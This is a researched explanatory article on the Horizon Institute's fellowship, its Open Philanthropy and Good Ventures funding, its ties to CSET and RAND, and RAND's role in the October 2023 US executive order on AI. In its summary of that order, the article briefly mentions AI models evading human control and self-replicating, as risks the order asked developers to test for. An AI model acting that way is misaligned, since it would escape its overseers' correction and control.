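# The Horizon Institute and the Open Philanthropy-funded AI policy network in Washington

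## What is the Horizon Institute, and who pays for it?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit in Washington, DC. It recruits people who know artificial intelligence, biotechnology or another new technology well, trains them in how government works, and usually pays their salaries while they spend up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded it in 2022. Its first large gift came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple also paid for much of the AI policy work at two research organisations, Georgetown University's CSET and RAND. By late 2023 critics were asking whether their money had given one school of thought too much influence over AI policy in Washington.

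Moskovitz and Tuna keep their charitable money in their own foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation, chooses most of the grantees. Its staff study a field, pick recipients and recommend a sum, which Good Ventures then commonly pays. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer control. This priority is often based on longtermism, the view that the interests of people who will live far in the future should weigh heavily in decisions now. On that view, even a small chance of human extinction justifies spending a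 great deal to prevent it.

Governments regulate both AI and biotechnology, so a funder with these worries has a reason to care who works in government. When Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship that later became Horizon's, it said the aim was to enlarge the community working "at the intersection of US policy and Open Philanthropy's longtermism-motivated work". Horizon's founders give a broader reason, which people with no interest in EA also accept, that the government is short of technical staff. Founders Pledge, in an evaluation for donors titled *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government below one percent and blames slow hiring and low pay. A founder of TechCongress, an older fellowship, told a House committee much the same in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). The testimony includes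 the Washington saying "Personnel is policy", which explains why donors like such programmes and why critics watch them.

### From a funder's project to a separate nonprofit

Zwetsloot got the idea from hiring. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls earning a doctorate in political science, working for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, and helping to launch CSET, a think tank, in 2019. There he met applicants who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, so CSET often hired policy people and taught them the basics of AI instead. He knew of few programmes that could have trained the technical applicants.

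Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no experience of running a nonprofit and no legal entity to receive the money, so the project began inside the funder as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, which went to fellows, some of their hosts and programme costs. Open Philanthropy named 15 fellows to that cohort, all working on AI or biosecurity.

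The evidence on how far Open Philanthropy steered the fellowship at this stage comes partly from the people involved. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports a statement by Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, that Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants until they could set up their own organisation, and that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing anyone. Zwetsloot also says that he ran it independently. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, under which the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy praised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship omitted the passage about shared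 interests, and both organisations deny screening for beliefs about AI risk. The funder's priorities therefore shaped the original call for applicants, regardless of who reviewed the applications.

Horizon took over as a separate nonprofit during 2022, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Horizon's founders had always planned for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. The board has since added people from outside effective altruism. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer of the United States in the first Trump administration, as a board member after the launch.

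### One fellow's path

Applications for the 2027 cohort were due by 30 August 2026. Applicants needed no background in policy, according to Horizon's announcement, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They chose one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank), and the selection process included written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. Horizon alone decides at this stage, and it planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

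From January to March she trains for about ten weeks, remotely and part-time so she can keep her job. Horizon sets the curriculum, which covers how the federal government works, who the main players are, and how to write a memo for an official with little time. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where she meets dozens of people already working in technology policy.

In April and May she looks for a host, and Horizon gives up most of its control at this stage. She decides which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on her applications and helps her prepare for interviews. Each host decides whether to make an offer, and if she gets several, she picks one. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. It can still affect the result through its introductions, and its choice of cohort determines which candidates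 the offices meet.

She starts work in the summer. Horizon pays her $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, get $78,000 and can be placed only at think tanks. Senior fellows, a grade introduced in this round, get $190,000 or more. Pay has risen quickly since 2023, when the ordinary salary was $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

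Her host assigns and supervises all of her work. The first term lasts twelve months, or six for a junior fellow, and she may renew it once. Some fellows change hosts between terms. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* profiles O'Neil, a biosecurity graduate who was to begin at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, and then move to the executive branch.

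### The law on outside pay

A private charity needs a legal basis to pay the salaries of people who work in government offices. Politico and the Washington Examiner's late-2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) as that basis for all of Horizon's government placements. This is correct for placements in agencies but wrong for those in the offices of senators and representatives.

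The IPA (5 U.S.C. §§ 3371–3376) allows temporary assignments to a "Federal agency". It defines that term to cover the executive agencies, the military departments, the courts and some named legislative-branch bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list does not include members' offices or congressional committees. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a support body fits that description much better than a senator's staff does.

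Where the Act does apply, eligible partners include universities, state governments and qualified nonprofits that deal with public management, but not companies, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Detailee*. The agency, the employee and the outside organisation negotiate the terms among themselves. An assignment can last up to two years, with extensions under some conditions. The parties may split the cost however they like, according to *Talent exchanges for state governments*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* confirms that one side may pay the whole salary. Fellows paid by an outside organisation must still follow the agency's ethics rules. In *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*,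 Cusick (2006), then head of the Office of Government Ethics, reminded agencies that the executive branch's standards of conduct apply in full to people on detail under the Act.

Congress makes its own rules for fellows. Senate Rule 41 requires anyone on outside pay who works full-time in a Senate office for more than ninety days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must also report to the Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much. The House ethics manual permits fellows paid by an outside sponsor as part of an educational programme, provided that their duties bring the sponsor no benefit beyond what the fellow learns. This condition is hard to apply when the sponsor's own donor has views on AI legislation, and critics later alleged a conflict of interest on these grounds.

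### Where the money comes from

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked in 2023 what portion of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine called the total spent on fellows "in flux". Form 990, the tax return that American charities file each year, gives part of the answer. The income, spending and assets below come from Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of Horizon's returns. The last column compares them with the gifts that donors reported in their own filings.

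| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year's end | Income traceable by name to Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,807,526 | $11,937,990 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,895,280 | none |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $20,024,961 | none |

Horizon booked its largest gift, $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, in 2022, although Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles donors' records, and the Washington Examiner both date it to 2023. When tax authorities test whether a charity has broad public support, they don't count as public whatever one donor gives above two percent of the total. Two percent of Horizon's 2022 income is $238,760, and Horizon reported an excess of $11,599,230. These add up to Good Ventures' gift to the dollar, which confirms the 2022 date. The other $100,000 of that year's income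 matches a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of the grantmaker, so Horizon had no income from other sources in its first year.

From 2022 to 2024, Horizon took in $29.4 million, of which $11.9 million, or about 41 percent, is traceable to Moskovitz and Tuna. The $2.9 million for the first cohort never passed through Horizon's books; adding it to both figures raises the share to 46 percent. Horizon spent $9.7 million over the same period, less than Good Ventures' single gift. Other donors' money has so far mostly gone into Horizon's reserves.

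The 41 percent is a minimum for Moskovitz and Tuna's share, because they may also have given through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction and later recommends grants, but the filings list the charity as the giver. Three such charities (National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy) gave Horizon $11.2 million in 2024, about 86 percent of that year's income. The couple may be among the people behind those accounts, or those people may have no connection with them; the filings don't show which. If all of the $11.2 million came from the couple, their share over the three years would be 79 percent, though nothing in the record shows that it did. The share could be higher still, because once Good Ventures' gift is moved to its proper year, the donors Grantable names for 2023 account for only $140,000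 of the $3.9 million Horizon received in contributions.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also manages donor-advised funds, reported a gift to Horizon of $6,451,344 for 2022. Horizon's income for that year was too low to include it, and the contributions it received in 2023 totalled less than the gift. A difference in accounting years, payment in instalments or a double entry could explain the mismatch. The grants in the donors' filings add up to $30.1 million, which is more than Horizon's total reported income.

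Smaller publicly named donors include the Packard Foundation, the Maurice Amado Foundation, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and Giving What We Can, an EA organisation. Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses donors who want to use the fellowship to achieve specific policy outcomes.

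When reporters asked about conflicts of interest in 2023, both Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress, among them TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Horizon made grants to both groups that year, so these older programmes were not wholly separate from Horizon's money. Cause IQ lists $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation, $150,000 to the AAAS and $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that also runs fellowships. With four smaller grants, the total was roughly $1.1 million, about a quarter of Horizon's spending that year. The AAAS grant was for general support. The grants to TechCongress's foundation and the Federation are labelled "Fellowship Grant", with no fellows named, and may have paid for Horizon's own fellows under another sponsor's arrangements or for other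 people. In 2024 Horizon made two grants, worth $147,000 together, according to Grantable.

### Its size in 2026

By its own count, Horizon has grown from 15 fellows in 2022 to about 100, though its figures vary. In January 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) put the number of people in full-time placements since 2022 at more than 80. Another advert that month, on Mediabistro, put the number the fellowship had helped into posts at more than 100. In July, the announcement for the 2027 cohort gave a figure of more than 100 fellows and alumni. The figures may differ because some include people Horizon had selected but not yet placed.

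That summer Horizon also opened a second route into government, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk advertised. It sends people to executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as a post can begin, so experienced candidates can avoid waiting most of a year, as they would in the main programme.

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in the offices of Republican members of Congress and six in those of Democrats, without saying whether it included committee staff. Those 15 may be too few to show a Republican tilt, and they make up fewer than one in five of Horizon's fellows. The rest went mainly to agencies, including the Departments of Defense, State and Commerce, and to think tanks ranging from the Heritage Foundation on the right to Brookings.

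Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs when their fellowships ended. Founders Pledge reported 100 percent at a time when the programme had about 50 current and former fellows, and added that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Both figures cover only the first job after the fellowship, and Horizon's announcement does not include how many former fellows are still in policy three or four years later.

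## How are CSET and RAND connected to Horizon and its funder?

CSET and RAND have both hosted Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy has given RAND about three times as much money as it is known to have given Horizon, and CSET about seven times as much. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, has run RAND since 2022 and once sat on an advisory board at Horizon.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy made or recommended at least eleven grants and gifts to the two think tanks between 2019 and 2025.

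| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 over five years | Launch of the centre | CSET, through Georgetown |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support | CSET, through Georgetown |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 over three years | General support | CSET, through Georgetown |
| After August 2021 | CSET | $3,330,000 over three years | Study of risky research in biology | CSET, within that project |
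| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | Matheny |
| May 2023 | RAND | $14,000,000 (Politico: $10,000,000) | Biosecurity | Matheny |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Training programme, research fund, graduate school, China centre | Matheny |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | Matheny |
| July 2024 | RAND | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology | Matheny |
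| August 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Matheny |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Same four purposes as in October 2023 | Matheny |

The grants to CSET total $105.25 million. Politico and the Washington Examiner arrived at $97 million by adding the launch grant to a $42 million increase that CSET announced in 2021. Their total leaves out the $8 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2021. The $42 million seems to combine the general support grant in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* with the smaller grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the biology project.

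In its early years CSET had hardly any income other than Open Philanthropy's grants. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists one exception, $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, and Open Philanthropy's grants alone account for that sum. They average about $15 million a year over the seven years, for a centre that had just over 50 full-time staff in 2021.

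The 2021 money was supposed to last through 2025, according to *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. In its annual report for 2023, CSET promised to diversify its funding. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. Six others, including Google.org and the Musk Foundation, have given between $1 million and $10 million, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have given less than $200,000 each. The list has no dates, so it doesn't show who pays for CSET's work in 2026.

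The gifts to RAND total $46 million if the biosecurity gift was $14 million, as Open Philanthropy reports. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* put that gift at $10 million, and the funder may have added to it afterwards. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government clients, so it could operate without these gifts. They matter much more to its AI work, where they helped pay for whole units. The latest gift, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, came six months before Open Philanthropy changed its name. No 2026 grant to either think tank has been found.

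RAND has also found other donors for this work. The Audacious Project, through which donors jointly fund large projects, raised about $38 million for Canary, a project in which RAND and METR, a smaller nonprofit, test AI models for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR's part, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

### Gifts at the chief executive's discretion

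Open Philanthropy let Matheny, RAND's chief executive, spend its gifts to the organization at his discretion, whereas foundations usually fund a project agreed with the recipient. RAND's government clients mostly commission research on their own questions, so the discretionary money lets him start work that no agency has ordered.

Matheny used the first gift to start a technology policy training programme and a fund for research on emerging technology, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* covers the October 2023 gift, part of which he gave to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. The $6 million in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* went only to that centre, which appears to have since been renamed the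 Center for AI, Security, and Technology, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. It belongs to a division that also includes a China Research Center and a centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

On these terms Open Philanthropy had no say over individual studies, but it had already decided to trust Matheny's judgement. It explained the first gift by citing his record at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and repeated that explanation a year later. Someone who agreed with the funder about which problems were urgent would probably spend the money much as the funder would have, without instructions.

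CSET's launch had depended on the same kind of trust. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that Matheny's leadership contributed substantially to the case for the grant, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left in early 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million, so by then its confidence was no longer in Matheny alone.

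Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials paid too much attention to staying ahead in technology and too little to accidents and arms races, and it hoped CSET would help change that. It took this view from a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy who is also a small donor to CSET and a trustee emeritus of RAND. One risk it listed for the grant was that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, might lead the government to regulate too early and do harm. So, at least in 2019, Open Philanthropy was not paying CSET to argue for strict regulation.

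### Jason Matheny and other shared staff

Matheny had a career in government before Open Philanthropy funded any of his work. He directed IARPA, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He had also worked in global health and co-founded the nonprofit New Harvest. Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and Politico later called him a luminary of the effective altruist community.

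In March 2021 he joined the Biden White House and held senior posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. RAND (2022) announced in June 2022 that he would become president and chief executive on 5 July. The first of the discretionary gifts came nine months later.

In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors of the AI company Anthropic. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that the seat had gone through a conflict-of-interest review and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Matheny gave up the seat that December. Anthropic said he did so to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work.

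His connection with Horizon was looser. The Washington Examiner reported that he was on its advisory board "at one point", without giving dates, though some accounts put him on its board. An advisory board does not govern the organisation, so the post gave him no formal control over Horizon's money or its choice of fellows. He was still RAND's president and chief executive in 2026, according to RAND's *Leadership*.

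Horizon's leaders have closer ties to CSET, where both Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes worked. Helen Toner was a senior research analyst at CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, before joining CSET's founding team, and she is now its executive director, according to CSET's *Our Team*. Luke Muehlhauser, an official at Open Philanthropy, investigated CSET's launch grant and recommended at least four of the gifts to RAND.

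CSET also sent people into government. It reported that by 2021 former staff were working for the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress. The 2019 grant page openly lists preparing staff and students for key policy roles among the centre's main goals.

### Fellows at the two think tanks

Open Philanthropy may support a Horizon fellow's work at CSET twice, through Horizon, which pays the fellow, and through CSET, whose staff supervise the fellow. Thomas Woodside and Matt Burtell both held such posts as junior fellows. Woodside had co-authored two machine learning papers before joining CSET, where he worked on closing the gap between technical and policy discussions of AI, according to FAS's *Thomas Woodside*. Lawfare's *Matthew Burtell* lists Burtell's post. In 2024, each wrote with Toner for a CSET series of primers that explains large language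 models to readers without a technical background and does not advocate a particular law.

Politico and the Washington Examiner both report that RAND has taken Horizon fellows as well, but neither names any.

RAND's own training programme is separate from Horizon's fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave the money directly to RAND, and Matheny assigned it to the programme. Four of the gifts, worth $21 million in total, also paid for other things, so the programme's cost is unclear. RAND's Center for AI, Security, and Technology has fellows too, according to Longterm Wiki. A "RAND fellow" working on AI may therefore never have dealt with Horizon, even if Moskovitz and Tuna's money helped pay for the post.

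### Ben Buchanan's move to the White House

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who studies cybersecurity, was on CSET's founding team and directed its CyberAI project. After Matheny went to the White House, he hired Buchanan to help with the administration's AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) bases this account on government documents that the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

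Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also covers Horizon's placements in agencies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. In a typical Horizon placement, Horizon bears the cost instead of the government.

The Examiner presented the case as a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of CSET's work, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time Buchanan and Matheny entered government. Buchanan then helped design limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. In a 2025 letter, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits, but Buchanan had begun this work well before then, so the letter is evidence that Anthropic agreed with the limits, not that it directed his work. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET do not mean its donors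 dictated anyone's opinions. CyberAI also had a second funder, the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $2 million for the project.

Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, had broken no law or ethics rule, and had reported only to Biden and the president's senior aides. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. None of the documents described in the article contradicts him. They do show a personal connection, in that the former head of a think tank brought one of its senior people into government to work on the subject they had both studied there.

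### What the think tanks promise about independence

CSET's rules are the most detailed. Staff must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET records them in an internal register, which it reviews regularly and whenever a new project starts. A researcher with a conflict may have to disclose it in the report or withdraw from the project. CSET chooses its topics from policymakers' questions and its staff's own proposals, and states that it does not advocate for policies. In 2021, though, it took credit for "helping to shape policy responses in Washington", which a think tank can do through its choice of topics and evidence without endorsing a bill.

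Tessa Baker, a CSET spokesperson, told Politico that the centre has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focus on harms AI already causes. In CSET's annual report for 2023, Dewey Murdick, then executive director, warned that policy discussion of AI governance and computing power can drift toward groupthink, which also hints at some independence.

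Hiday, of RAND, said "strict guidelines" stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and denied that the 2023 gifts had any bearing on its AI recommendations. Such guidelines can stop a donor from changing a study's conclusions, but they have less effect on which studies exist, because donors can choose which fields to fund. RAND's critics have produced no case of Open Philanthropy altering a finding, but Open Philanthropy's gifts did enlarge RAND's AI staff and programmes.

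Open Philanthropy also funded other think tanks. The Center for a New American Security, which works on defence and foreign policy, received several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre. A spokesperson said the centre takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission.

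## How far did the network shape the October 2023 executive order on AI?

RAND advised the White House on Executive Order 14110, as its chief executive and spokesperson have acknowledged. The drafts its staff reportedly supplied are not public, so it is unknown how much of the order's text they wrote. No public evidence connects Horizon or its fellows to the drafting.

### What the order required

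President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. CSET's staff likewise class the order as applying mainly to government in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in AGORA, their database of AI laws. The main demands on companies are in section 4.2.

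| Who | What they had to do | Threshold | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" | Report on training, planned or under way; who owns and holds the model's weights; the physical and digital security around both; and test results, with any safety measures taken | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or more than 10²³ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Defense Production Act |
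| Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster | Report its existence, location and total computing power | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second | Defense Production Act |
| US cloud providers | Report foreign customers who train a large model, including through foreign resellers | More than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster of the size above | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
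| Foreign resellers of US cloud services | Verify the identity of foreign account holders | Any account, unless Commerce grants an exemption | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

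The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to impose the first two duties under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The cloud duties rested on a law for national emergencies involving foreign threats, and Commerce had to propose regulations before they could take effect. Commerce could also replace the computing thresholds, which Biden set as a stopgap. A cluster of the reportable size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A real training run would take longer because no cluster runs at its maximum throughout.

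The test results were to come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report results only from tests they had already run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

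Section 4, on safety and security, fills about a quarter of the order. It also includes rules on buying synthetic DNA, a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, and work on labelling AI-generated content. Much of the rest deals with subjects that are not specific to catastrophic risk:

- On bias, Biden committed the government to standards against unlawful discrimination, including in the justice system. He cited his administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an order on racial equity.
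- On privacy, agencies were to collect and keep personal data lawfully and securely, and to use technical tools that protect it.
- On work, the order promised job training and a say for unions. It opposed uses of AI that worsen job quality or subject workers to undue surveillance.
- On immigration, the State Department and Homeland Security were to speed up visas for AI specialists and review the routes for people of "extraordinary ability". The Labor Department was to ask the public which AI jobs lacked enough American workers.
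- On government use, agencies were to hire AI specialists and train their existing staff. The administration followed this in 2024 with a directive, described by Fortune (2025), under which agencies had to show that their AI tools did not harm the public or stop using them.

### What RAND did, and who says so

The earliest account comes from Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. According to the Washington Examiner, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" both the latest limits on exports and "a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. Matheny was in a good position to know what RAND had sent and probably had some idea of how officials used it. But he was also telling employees that their work mattered, which gave him a reason to describe it generously. "Informed" could mean that officials found a briefing useful or that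 they copied whole paragraphs.

RAND's public account is more modest. In Politico's December 2023 report, a RAND spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND knew what it had contributed, but it had a reason to play that down because reporters were by then asking about its donors. The two statements are compatible, since recommendations can inform an order.

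Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, brought the drafting claim to Congress. In a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Politico's report that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz wanted to show that the order continued what he saw as the administration's censorship of social media. He wrote less than eight weeks before a presidential election in which Vice President Harris, whom he called the "AI Czar", was the Democratic candidate.

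Cruz took the allegation from the newspaper and produced no drafts. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024), he asked RAND to explain its role in detail, list its meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023, and hand over the research it had given the government. These requests suggest that he did not already have the documents.

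He was also careless with facts. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help with drafting, but Matheny had spoken at an internal meeting and had talked about analyses, not drafting. He placed Matheny on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nine months after Matheny had left it. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. These mistakes don't disprove Politico's report about the drafts, but the letter adds no independent evidence for it.

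Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He thought their work might have influenced parts of it indirectly, though not the security rules. He also objected to the suspicion itself, because RAND had advised policymakers for decades: "It is literally what we do." His centre was one of the smallest at RAND, and his denial does not cover what Matheny or other colleagues did.

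Nevo is right that advice of this kind is ordinary work for RAND. The critics object to who paid for it. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million in the same month as the order, but none of these accounts describes the funder suggesting, commissioning or reviewing RAND's advice to the White House.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz also wrote in his letter that the order captures all six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Jeff Alstott, the senior information scientist, who testified before a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists two other witnesses: Dewey Murdick, then head of CSET, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank.

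In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned that AI could help a lone attacker cause a pandemic. He wanted the government to oversee hardware, training and release. Cruz cited this testimony and the order in a footnote but did not compare them point by point.

| Alstott's recommendation | Closest text in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
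| 1. Operators of very large clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Section 4.2 requires reports on clusters. Cloud providers report on foreign customers only, and there is no security standard for clusters | Partial |
| 2. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft and leaks | Section 4.2 has the same threshold, but developers only report what protection they have | Partial |
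| 3. Frontier models undergo independent assessment before training, during it and before release, and unsafe ones wait until developers fix them | Developers report test results, and the Energy Department builds its own testing tools. There is no compulsory independent assessment and no power to delay a model | Partial, without the central demand |
| 4. Companies and government get a safe harbour in which to share safety problems | Nothing in section 4 | None |
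| 5. Providers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Section 4.4 encourages customer screening. Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow the framework | Partial |
| 6. Synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, undergoes screening for dangerous sequences | The same framework and purchasing condition apply, with no set length | Partial |

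The order includes five of Alstott's six proposals in part and omits the sixth. The overlap is considerable, but Cruz's claim is too strong. In most cases, Alstott proposed a legal requirement and the order has a weaker measure, either a duty to report or a condition on federal research money.

The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponded to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, ten times Alstott's figure of 10,000 chips. The H100, the leading chip for training AI in 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Even if the White House took the idea of cluster reporting from RAND, it set a different threshold.

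The threshold for models, however, is identical in both texts. This is their most specific match and the best support for Cruz's suspicion, but it is weak evidence of copying, because 10²⁶ was a natural choice for anyone who wanted a round number just above the existing models. Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system to date.

Several of the ideas also had earlier sources. The section on cloud customers extends Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Nevo pointed out that AI companies had included protection for model weights in their voluntary commitments to the White House months before RAND's own report on the subject. On synthetic DNA, Biden told his science office to build on existing government guidance. RAND's proposals were also public. Alstott noted that his testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny, and an official could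 have taken the proposals from that testimony without any contact with RAND.

Even a perfect match would not show who influenced whom. Cruz assumed that the ideas went from RAND to the White House, but Alstott and Matheny may have brought some of them from the Biden White House, where they worked together before joining RAND. Officials and RAND staff could also have drawn on the same outside researchers. The testimony is consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart would require dated drafts from both sides, or an account from the officials who decided what to keep. One of those officials was probably Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide described as a "driving force" behind the order in a VentureBeat article that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

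Whatever access RAND had, it did not get its most demanding proposal into the order. Alstott compared the independent assessments he proposed to the federal review of rocket launches, which made this the recommendation closest to licensing. The White House left out both the compulsory assessment and the power to hold a model back.

### Horizon and CSET

The public record contains no draft, meeting or named fellow that connects Horizon to the order. Two weeks before Biden signed it, Lazzaro (2023) claimed in Fortune that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were "directly influencing AI policy" from congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These jobs do give people opportunities to influence policy, but the White House issued this order, so a fellow in a senator's office would have had no formal part in writing it.

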